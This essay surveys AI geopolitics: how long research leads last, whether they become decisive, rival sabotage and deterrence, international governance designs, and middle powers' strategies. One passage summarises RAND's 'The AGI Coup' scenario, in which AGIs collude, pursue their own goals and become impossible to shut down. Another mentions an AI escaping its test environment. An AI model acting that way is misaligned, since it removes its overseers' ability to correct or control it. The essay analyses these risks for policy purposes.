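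How much AI speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes, as well as on the share AI does. If research were a chain of tasks, and AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, the whole chain would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, as in the worked example, AI would have to do half the work instantly, and for a tenfold speed-up, nine-tenths. Real research doesn't fit this model exactly, because AI can also try many more ideas at once if there are enough chips. But slow human decisions and long experiments could hold the pace down long after AI takes over most of the tasks.

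The second step depends on the leader keeping its gains to itself. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which is a wide range for an argument in which months matter. Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher whom Grace quotes, doubts that one insight will produce a large gap. In nine years of AI research, he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. If progress comes from many small improvements, it is harder for rivals to copy all at once, but the leader also has no single secret that decides the race.

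AI developers also sell what they make. Grace expects that either selling or hoarding will be clearly better for a successful project, depending on its situation, and suggests that a lone inventor of writing should not have hoarded it in the hope of taking power. A company that sells access to its best model earns money for the next one, but it also gives competitors a chance to distill the model by training their own on its outputs. If Chinese developers have been doing this to American models on a large scale, as Anthropic and OpenAI allege, the sales that help fund American models have also helped Chinese developers catch up.

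Open-weight models also limit how long a lead can last. Once anyone releases weights that match what the leader had some months ago, every government with enough chips has that capability too. As long as developers keep releasing weights, the delay between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore roughly the longest a leader can keep a capability from other well-equipped states. This delay is a weaker guide to leads in models that a company uses internally and never sells.

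A lead in chips may well outlast a lead in models. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that national power will depend on how capable AI systems are and how many chips a country has to run them. A country with a perfect copy of the leader's model but a fifth as many chips could run about a fifth as many copies. In the "Big AI" scenario of Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, American companies dominate largely because they have the best access to chips, China can't overcome the export restrictions, and training costs billions of dollars. AI agents still need human oversight in this scenario, so one country can become dominant without fully automated research.

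However, the leader has to want to keep its lead, and the US government also has other goals. It has approved the shipment of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for Chinese companies while restricting many other sales. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts have fared, Dubach finds him more convincing on trends in computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected a security response, not commercial deals and looser export controls. This weakens the case for American dominance in particular, which depends on Washington guarding its advantage consistently for years.

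### Whether better AI becomes power over others

In a dissenting note for Grace's summary, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies normally spread across the world, or at least across a country or a wartime coalition, because they are worth more to their inventors when more people use them. He adds that a small group with better technology would still usually do further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. In the worked example, the ratio would take about four years to grow from 2 to 10,000, even if the follower never sped up and capability turned directly into productivity.

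A large country would need a much smaller advantage. A country that already produced a quarter of the world's output could match everyone else combined if its productivity tripled and nobody else's rose. That would be harder than it sounds, because the gain would have to extend to its farms, mines and factories as well as its software companies. Still, Christiano's objection is much stronger against the idea of a start-up taking over the world than against the idea of a superpower doing so.

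In the discussion below Grace's summary, a reader replied that a project doesn't need to outproduce the whole world and might only need to overcome the most important armies. Christiano thought a company with an economically dominant AI would more likely have its assets confiscated by force. That seems right while governments still have the stronger armies, and it suggests that a dominant company would soon become a national project or have to cooperate with one.

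Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most conflicts without upsetting nuclear deterrence. It might come from advanced drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well. Possible routes include sensors that reveal submarines' locations, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

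Only a strategic monopoly would clearly force a nuclear-armed rival to accept the leader's terms. It is also the harder one to reach quickly, because even if AI designed an ocean-wide sensor network in an afternoon, someone would still have to build and install it. Rivals might notice and respond by building more missiles or hiding them differently. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists questions to ask about any claimed route to domination: which actors could use it, what materials it needs, how long they would have to control the AI, and what could counter it. A cyberweapon could be ready quickly because it needs only a computer, but it is less suited to disarming a country whose missiles don't depend on the internet.

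The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Readers of Grace's summary disagree about whether this was a decisive advantage. One thinks the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The United States never tried, so the monopoly mostly shows that a state can be the only one with an extraordinary weapon for four years and still not rule the world, though some leaders might be less restrained than President Truman.

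### Who would dominate in RAND's scenarios

In four of RAND's eight futures, one actor leads the development of AGI. These four differ in who benefits, and only one involves the leader simply winning the race to invent it.

In "The New '90s", a scenario by Pavel and colleagues, AI favours attackers over defenders, so the US government takes direct control of its development, in close partnership with American companies. Other countries create comparable AGIs more than a year later and take years longer to put them to use. They might lag because China lacks computing power, American laboratories guard their secrets well, or nobody finds another technical route. The United States then uses AGI to advance materials science, biology and manufacturing, and decides who else gets access.

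For this scenario to happen, the United States would need AGI that works as intended and doesn't undermine the state's legitimacy at home, and the country would have to rely far less on others than it does now. Pavel and colleagues admit that historical parallels are weak, but suggest as examples Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution and the American position after the Cold War. Britain's lead brought it enormous influence and an empire, but other countries still industrialised.

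In "Authoritarian Advantage," China dominates because it uses AGI more widely. It offers surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. AGI also helps with an old problem for dictators, which is that their subordinates tell them what they want to hear. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest, and its attempts to do without Chinese manufacturing hurt growth and annoy its allies.

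This scenario usefully challenges the idea that the first to build AGI must win. But the part about honest advice depends on Pavel and colleagues' optimistic description of AGI systems as inherently loyal and presumably truthful. A ruler who punishes bad news might well train a system that flatters him too. The scenario also fits poorly among the centralised ones, because China's advantage in it comes mostly from adoption rather than from being the only country with AGI.

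In "The AGI Coup", the AGIs end up in charge instead of the people who built them. A few companies race to build AGI with safeguards that are too weak, and firms and armies that are slow to adopt it fall behind. The AGIs coordinate with one another, pursue their own goals and become so essential that people can't turn them off. For this to happen, capable AIs must acquire harmful goals, human oversight must fail, and the systems must be able to collude and together overpower governments. Pavel and colleagues cite some early research suggesting that language models can collude, but say that their scenario assumes far more collusion than anyone has demonstrated. They don't try to explain how the coup would work.

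"The AGI Coup" still matters for the dominance argument, because a state that cuts corners on safety to gain a few months may lose control of the AI that was supposed to make it dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues think anyone who starts a full-speed intelligence recursion with current safeguards will probably lose control. Özcan and colleagues imagine control passing to companies instead. In "Silicon Blackmail", one of the two endings of "Big AI", a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

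### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

The fourth step assumes that rivals do nothing while the leader pulls ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop a superintelligence project before it is finished. Rivals have strong reasons to do so, because they would be at the mercy of a state that controlled superintelligence and might all die if that state lost control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

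Their attackers would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, for example by coercing an insider into tampering with training data or by hacking a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons. Missile strikes on data centres would come later still, although on this account they would probably be unnecessary. Burying the data centres would not help much, because insiders and hackers could still get in. It could also make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

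They therefore see an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence as self-defeating. Satellites could easily spot it, and many of its best researchers would be Chinese nationals. China would see the project as an attempt to gain power over China and would act before the project succeeded.

In RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing," China sees the American lead growing, fears falling permanently behind, and takes drastic action, perhaps threatening military force to take control of Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which followed American economic sanctions. They add that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close trade ties with its rival, which might make it more cautious. China's beliefs about AGI may matter more than what AGI can do, so a company that exaggerates its progress to investors could also frighten a foreign government.

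*Superintelligence Strategy* plausibly argues that a race for monopoly is dangerous, but its account of stability is less convincing. Critics have raised one serious problem, and there are at least two others.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but argues that AI-driven advances in monitoring may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable. A government might continue its project because it doubted that anyone would start a war over a data centre.

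Secrecy also works against deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because sabotage is hard to notice when training runs are already unpredictable. But a government that blames a failed run on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve, while a government that suspects sabotage every time a run fails may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

States would also have to decide what should trigger an attack. A data centre can serve ordinary customers one month and run AI research the next, and a rival might discover the change only after the leader had gained a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a facility is breaking the rules. Inspections would help, but states that could agree on them would already be some way towards a treaty.

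*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. It argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it can get through the transition safely whoever is ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, because they think a data centre that nobody can sabotage looks like preparation for a bid for monopoly.

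The disagreement is largely about whether a lead in AI is decisive. A state can safely let its rival get ahead for a while if the lead isn't decisive, and resilience is then the safer policy. But if a lead is decisive, waiting could be fatal, and the threat of sabotage becomes much more credible. Believing that a lead is decisive therefore makes one government want to race and gives its rival a reason to attack.

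### How to find out how long a lead lasts

Researchers could learn a lot by tracking how many months rival countries lag behind the leader. For each important capability, they would use the same unpublished tests to record when the leading developer first had it and when a developer in a rival country first matched it. They would then see whether the lag changed over several generations of models as AI did more of the research.

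If the delay stayed about the same, the follower would be making the same progress a little later, as in the second version of the worked example. If the delay grew steadily, and trade restrictions or a chip shortage didn't explain it, that would be good evidence that the research feedback was helping mainly the leader. The dates would have to come from inside the laboratories, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Governments could require their own developers to report these dates, but would need spies or an agreement to learn the other side's.

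Judging whether a lead is decisive also requires knowing how long it takes to turn a new capability into something that rivals can't resist. A four-month lead does little for a state that needs three years to build and deploy the weapons its AI has designed, but it could matter a great deal if four months of better hacking were enough to disable a rival's defences.

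## The view that states will agree on common governance

A government that isn't sure it would win the AI race, or survive another country's mistakes during it, has a reason to agree on limits with its rivals. Some writers therefore hope for unified governance, meaning one set of binding rules or one authority that covers every developer of frontier models. Others would settle for something much weaker, such as a shared scientific panel. Common governance would rest on consent rather than dominance, although an authority strong enough to overrule every state would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

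### The case for unity by consent

Some of the dangers of advanced AI don't stay in the country that creates them. A system running in one country can hack hospitals in another, and a disease designed with AI's help could spread anywhere. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as a reason for supporting international oversight. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes him as saying "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation".

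Strict rules at home offer limited protection if other countries have weak ones. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel can hold water only up to the height of its shortest stave.

If two rival projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms everybody, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). A country that cancels only its own project lowers the risk to 10 per cent and gives its rival the lead, while cancelling both projects removes the risk. A purely selfish government could therefore refuse to stop alone but still want both to stop. With five such projects, the risk is about 41 per cent, and one country's withdrawal lowers it only to 34 per cent.

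The argument depends on governments taking the danger seriously. A government that puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand will probably prefer to try to lead in AI.

Advocates also think an agreement is practical, because few governments would have to join at first. A defence and technology adviser makes this point in *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, published in The Indian Express, calling China "the only country besides America with genuine frontier capability". In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly conclude that avoiding the worst outcomes will probably take cooperation between all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. Their report summarises a March 2025 workshop that a Canadian think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office held for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives.

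This concentration may not last. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. An agreement for half a dozen developers might then have to cover dozens. That is a good reason to negotiate early, but it also means that any limit based on computing power would have to be lowered regularly.

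### How much authority states would pool

Proposals for common governance differ mainly in how much authority states would hand over. Most contain little about enforcement, so several of the triggers in this table are inferred from the designs rather than stated by their supporters.

| Design | What states would give up | What would trigger enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Very little | Nothing, because the panel only advises |
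| Incident reporting | Secrecy about serious failures | Hiding an incident, if reporting were mandatory |
| Common thresholds and testing | Freedom to let their companies build or release models on their own terms | A model that crosses a threshold without passing the tests |
| International inspectorate | Privacy of data centres and chip records | Undeclared chips, a refused inspection or a forbidden training run |
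| Joint development project | Independent work at the frontier | A large training run outside the project |
| Treaty halting development | The most advanced AI, at least for a time | Any attempt to build a system above the limit |

The model for scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review research for governments but can't require anyone to act. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the World Internet Conference wants it to support a system for classifying frontier risks and warning of them early. A trusted panel could narrow the disagreements about danger that make joint restraint difficult. It probably wouldn't be enough alone, because governments have accepted the IPCC's findings for decades while global emissions have kept rising.

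Incident reporting has more political support than most of the stronger designs. In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. Twenty-two political leaders backed it, but the leaders of the United States and China did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

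One precedent for a rule on reporting AI incidents is the convention that requires states to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. But neighbours can detect radiation themselves, so a government gains little by staying silent. An AI system that escapes its test environment may leave no trace outside the company's own logs, so a reporting rule for AI would depend much more on honesty or on access to those logs.

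The leaders also want mandatory testing before deployment. They ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They don't say what the thresholds should be, and they apparently propose no response to crossing one beyond a meeting of states.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota would go further and require authorisation before anyone develops a system above a threshold. Scientists would estimate the system's benefits and risks, and a political process, ideally involving citizens, would decide how much risk is acceptable. Requiring authorisation before development would also cover models that a company uses for its own AI research but never releases, which pre-release tests would miss.

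Proposals for an inspectorate usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The adviser writing in The Indian Express would limit such verification to the most capable systems, base it on monitoring computing power, and pair it with binding national laws wherever frontier laboratories operate.

The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency doesn't punish states itself. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have vetoes on the Council, so an exact copy of the IAEA for AI would have no way to force either to comply. Haydn Belfield, who researches AI policy, has suggested making access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight. This would put real pressure on countries that buy their chips, but much less on a country that can make its own.

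In a joint project, states would build frontier AI together. The strictest version, the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, would be the only body in the world permitted to develop the most advanced systems. Belfield's version is a large public-private project led by the United States and its allies. It would reduce competition among the allies, but unless China joined, its government would see the project as much like the American "Manhattan Project" that Hendrycks and colleagues warn against.

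Supporters of a halt disagree about how long it should last. The campaign group PauseAI wants to stop training the most advanced general-purpose systems until scientists and the public are broadly confident that developers can control them. The plan *A Narrow Path* would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report a recommendation from their workshop that nobody develop AGI until a "legitimate and qualified" process finds the global risk tolerable. If the leading powers won't cooperate yet, they want other governments to lay foundations for agreements that those powers could join later.

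An open-ended halt may be harder to negotiate than a fixed-term one. Whoever judges that AI has become safe enough also decides when the race restarts, and the country with the most chips in storage would benefit most from the restart.

### A Chinese case for a UN system

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report on global governance for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Its writers, mostly from Chinese research institutes, argue that a single country's rules cannot easily contain AI, yet no country can escape its effects.

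The report proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It would set standards and have some oversight powers, and international conventions could gradually turn its rules into obligations. Experts would handle routine risks, and senior political leaders would handle the most serious ones. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict funding or stop a dangerous deployment. The report doesn't say who could declare an emergency or what would happen if a major power refused to stop.

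It also gives much more attention to poorer countries than most Western proposals. It cites UN figures showing that 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. It proposes that rich countries and development banks help others obtain computing power and skills through special funds, bonds, and debt relief for countries that meet development targets. This could make oversight attractive to governments that have no frontier developers to regulate and might otherwise see the rules as a way of keeping them behind.

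Some of these aims conflict. The report calls for more sharing of algorithms and computing power, but also for international rules on both to stop dangerous uses from spreading. Its criticism of export controls and "technological blockades" is close to Beijing's official position, but it also lists open-source algorithms among the resources that need international rules. Such rules could restrict the open-weight models that have helped Chinese developers win users abroad.

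### Deterrence shared among several states

Another design is meant to create a strong central body that states don't have to trust. It builds on Hendrycks and colleagues' idea that rivals would sabotage any project that threatened them. An international organisation would keep most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities, coordinate development there and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Each member state would also have its own means of detecting and stopping dangerous work. These would range from off-switches that several states control together to, in extreme cases, intervention by one state alone.

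The members would stay sovereign, because none would have to rely on the organisation for protection. Each would also be bound, because the others could stop its projects. The organisation itself couldn't easily become tyrannical if France or Britain could shut down its data centres. Countries like these could found it as an open coalition and announce in advance what would make them intervene, hoping that the United States and China would come to see joining as safer than staying out.

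Spreading the power to intervene makes a mistaken intervention more likely. If ten members each had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of intervening by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken intervention would be about 18 per cent a year. The members could require a majority vote, but a state that feared the majority could then no longer protect itself by intervening alone. It's also doubtful that a middle power would attack an American or Chinese data centre, or that an agreement states joined under such a threat would rest on consent.

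### "The Corked Bottle"

RAND's "The Corked Bottle" describes a hypothetical treaty that slows AGI development without ending the rivalry behind it. An AI accident, perhaps a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into agreeing to restrict AGI development and let international monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both sign but continue to fund powerful AGI work outside the treaty's limits, although much more slowly than before.

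Each side suspects the other of cheating because verification is patchy. Governments look for indirect signs, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or a sudden rise in economic growth. Their armed forces explore military uses of AGI but struggle to test whether the systems are reliable. Pavel and colleagues describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of the two powers is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. They consider it stable for now but always close to collapse.

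Three conditions make even this partial halt possible. The accident happens early enough for governments to restrict access before AGI spreads. AGI remains expensive or difficult to build, so the treaty has to restrain only a few actors and can keep the technology away from terrorists and other groups outside government control. Both powers also fear what their own systems might do, so they have a reason to be cautious even if they don't trust each other.

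If the warning came after AGI had become cheap, the same fear probably wouldn't produce an agreement, since dozens of governments and companies would have to stop at the same time. Pavel and colleagues treat that world as a separate scenario, "The Wild Frontier", in which states can't control who has AGI.

"The Corked Bottle" compares its treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The comparison is useful for monitoring, but it makes agreement look more likely than it is. The 1968 treaty let five nuclear powers keep their weapons and mainly asked other countries not to acquire them, whereas the treaty in "The Corked Bottle" would require the two strongest countries to restrict themselves.

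### Objections to central control

The US government objects in principle to any centralised international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected it at the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to The Indian Express.

People who favour international governance also worry about concentrating power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list "global tyranny due to AI control by a single unconstrained actor" among the main risks of AI, and they want checks against control by any "single country or global faction". An authority that could stop every AI project in the world, or that ran the only one, might become such an actor. A bad national government can be defeated in war, or its citizens can leave, but people would have far fewer ways to escape a bad world authority, especially one with the best AI.

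Other critics think the process would be too slow. The adviser in The Indian Express points to negotiations over cyberattacks. A UN group of experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. The next round of talks broke down, the General Assembly then set up two competing groups, and the permanent body that followed still can't bind anyone. In his view, such a process "cannot keep pace with a technology whose capabilities shift every few months". The World Internet Conference concedes that international rules usually take years, while AI changes by the month or even the week.

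Supporters can reply that only the founding agreement has to be slow. States could delegate technical details, such as the level of a threshold, to a standing body that updates them every few months. But a body that can change the rules without each government's approval has considerable independent power, which strengthens the objection about tyranny. Giving every state a veto would limit that power but make the body slow again. The shared scientific panel avoids this problem only because it has no power that could be misused.

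The adviser also warns that without Beijing, a regime "would become a Western club, inviting a parallel Chinese bloc of standards". Chinese open-weight models are already in use across Asia, Africa and Latin America, so rules that covered only Western developers would miss much of the AI that people there rely on. He wants middle powers to design a regime that both the United States and China could join later.

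### Fragmented coexistence

States may end up with common rules for some AI and none for the rest. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, calls this outcome "fragmented coexistence". He distinguishes "low-AGI", commercial systems that serve the public, from "high-AGI", systems that states build for war and intelligence. The labels refer to a system's purpose and the institutions behind it, not its capability. He predicts that countries will share standards on matters such as transparency and bias in commercial AI, and perhaps some limited verification, while their secret military programmes compete without agreed limits.

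Max adapts the political scientist Tom Casier's theory of relations between the European Union and Russia. The theory draws on psychological research suggesting that people think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is distant. Engineers and regulators from rival countries meet, work on specific problems and come to see one another as people with particular interests. Security officials rarely deal with their counterparts directly, so they tend to rely on a simplified picture of the enemy.

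Cooperation between the engineers therefore does little to change the minds of the security officials. The security rivalry, in turn, usually spreads to commerce only through a deliberate political decision, such as an export control. Max expects governments to fight over the boundary between the two, with some trying to reclassify commercial AI as a security matter and others resisting. For this reason he thinks proposals for one comprehensive regime face "structural obstacles beyond diplomatic will or institutional design".

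Relations between the United States and China in late 2026 fit this picture fairly well. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as The Indian Express notes, but Washington still tightened its chip rules later. Max's main historical example is now less convincing. He cites Casier's 2020 account of how energy trade between the EU and Russia survived years of political crisis as evidence of a stable balance. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, however, European countries drastically cut their imports of Russian gas, which suggests that cooperation in one area can survive considerable hostility in another, but not a major war.

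Civilian and military AI may also be harder to separate than gas and diplomacy, because the same models and chips can serve both banks and armies. If inspectors could enter only civilian data centres, a government could avoid a limit by moving the work to a military one. Shared civilian standards would still help prevent accidents with commercial systems, which most people are more likely to encounter. They would do much less about an arms race, because the rules would not cover the systems that rivals fear most.

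## The view that many countries will go their own ways

States may not even agree on shared civilian standards. If nobody wins the AI race and there is no treaty, each government has to decide for itself what to buy, ban and build at home. People who expect a patchwork think these decisions will keep differing, leaving dozens of national approaches instead of two blocs or a single order.

Governments often justify their own course by appealing to AI sovereignty, which is a state's ability to obtain, run and govern AI without another state's permission. Hardly any state has full sovereignty. Much of the debate about the patchwork is therefore about how much a country without a frontier developer can get, and whether it is worth having.

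### The rules in Europe, America and China

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on states caught between the great powers, contrasts an American model led by companies and investors, a Chinese model led by the state and a European model centred on rights. These labels are roughly right, but the main rules in force in late 2026 show the differences more clearly.

| | European Union | United States | China |
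|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Offering a general-purpose model, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations, or using AI for certain purposes | Exporting controlled technology (federal law), or training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (California) | Offering generative AI to the public, with extra checks if the service could sway public opinion |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other uses | The Commerce Department for exports, the state attorney general in California | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |
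| What a breach can cost | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million for general-purpose models, and 7 per cent or €35 million for banned uses, whichever is higher | Up to 20 years in prison for wilful export violations, and up to $1 million per violation in California | Suspension of the service, plus fines under cybersecurity and privacy laws |

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a sign of danger. Developers of models above a compute threshold have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. China's 2023 measures on generative AI mostly cover the content that services provide to the public, so they apply regardless of model size, and a company can use even a very capable model in-house without triggering them. In the United States, no federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier developers, who mostly make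 voluntary commitments, but California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Suppose a company trained a chatbot with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and offered it in the EU, California and China. It would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but fall below California's threshold. In China, it would need a security assessment and registration if it could sway public opinion, as would a chatbot a thousand times smaller. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million over a general-purpose model, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

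The US approach to AI regulation is voluntary, but the government can still restrict companies through powers that are not in any AI law. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that the order to Anthropic came less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because these were the strongest tool available at short notice. European law is stricter on paper, but companies can read it in advance, whereas nobody outside Washington could have planned for the June order.

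The gap between Europe and America is also narrowing. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026 according to National Law Review, postponed the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes growing alignment as governments in Europe and elsewhere turn from new regulation towards economic growth. Countries also copy one another. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that South Korea has followed the EU's risk-based approach, while Japan has published guidelines for businesses. Even if countries set their own rules, there may therefore be far fewer kinds of rules than countries.

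### Which parts of AI a country can control

Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, describe AI as a stack that runs from minerals and energy at the bottom through chips, networks, data centres, data and models to applications at the top. They conclude that almost no country can control the whole stack. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies, spreads them across suppliers and keeps the ability to switch. Their advice calls for some caution because both think tanks take donations from large American technology companies, which would lose sales if countries tried to do without their products. Still, the claim about the whole stack is hard to dispute.

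Chips are the hardest layer of the AI stack for a country to control. A middle power can own a part of the supply chain that everyone needs and still depend on other countries for the rest. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands leverage, but a Dutch ministry that wants AI chips still needs an American design and probably a Taiwanese factory.

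Countries find it easier to build data centres than to control them. Under a 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI group aligned with the Emirati state, the United Arab Emirates owns the physical infrastructure while Microsoft operates it. Tanner and colleagues point out that this leaves many governance and security decisions to an American company. It is also difficult to match the scale of the United States and China, which host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said at a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026) that European data centre projects rely on public money and cautious investors, whereas American companies readily make huge speculative bets.

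A middle power can make AI models, though probably not the best ones. According to ECFR, the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. Countries with smaller budgets can pursue other goals. Singapore, for example, put roughly $52 million into SEA-LION, a project for models in Southeast Asian languages that does not try to match the frontier. A government can also download and adapt an open-weight model, which is even cheaper.

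Tanner and colleagues think applications are where most countries can realistically exercise sovereignty, because a government or firm can adapt them to local law, language and industry. Germany, for example, has no dominant frontier developer but has many factories that could use AI. But an application depends on the layers below it. If the owner of the underlying model withdraws it, the application stops working unless its developers have made it easy to switch to another model.

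### Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and France

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in hedging, which means keeping ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on either. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, visited Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he attended the ceremony in Shanghai that made Kazakhstan a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation.

Kazakhstan has only about 21 million people, but it has minerals needed for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres. It has signed a deal for a "data centre valley", involving Nvidia and worth up to $10 billion in investment. Local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first is the upper limit of a plan and the second is one year's investment across the economy, but they show why Kazakhstan wants to keep both partners.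 It also hopes that the Chinese organisation will give it a voice in AI standards.

Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging" but called her country's position "very precarious". The State Department's warning against substantial work on rival projects could force Kazakhstan to choose a side. The American chip rule of November 2026 is a more immediate constraint. It lets Kazakhstan have American hardware and Chinese investors, but restricts its use of that hardware to serve Chinese customers.

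Saudi Arabia uses both Chinese models and American chips, but it depends more on the United States than on China for its AI. Washington can stop the next shipment of chips, while the Chinese developer can't take back a model that the Saudis have already downloaded.

France is trying to depend on neither power, at least for models. Its leading developer, Mistral, released a model in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese models. But France still has to import its most advanced chips, and French developers have to follow EU rules that France can't change alone. Few other middle powers have a company like Mistral, so most couldn't achieve even this partial independence.

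### What middle powers can and cannot do

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that countries need strategies for using AI in line with their own interests. Chatham House describes four, each with a serious cost:

- A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have. It has to choose the right part years ahead and then keep it. Britain let Google buy the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, and the paper considers this a major strategic loss.
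- It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States. This is fast and fairly cheap, but the junior partner suffers if the relationship sours.
- It can share costs and bargaining power with others, as EU members do. The partners have to trust one another and keep to common decisions.
- It can hedge. Japan combines American computing power with domestic telecoms firms and its own Japanese-language models. Hedging takes engineers who can make different systems work together, and it may make every supplier suspicious.

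Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a country's best choice depends on how fast AI improves and what they call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and a reason to ration the best models, so a country needs something that Washington can't easily do without. If the gap is small, a country can run a cheap model and put its effort into using it well.

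Since governments don't know which world they will get, the Carnegie team favours leverage over supply chains, which helps in almost every case and most of all in the dangerous ones. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, cautions that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. Leverage is therefore most useful when a country never has to use it. If the Netherlands cut off supplies of chipmaking machines during a dispute, for example, the American government would have a strong reason to pay for a replacement.

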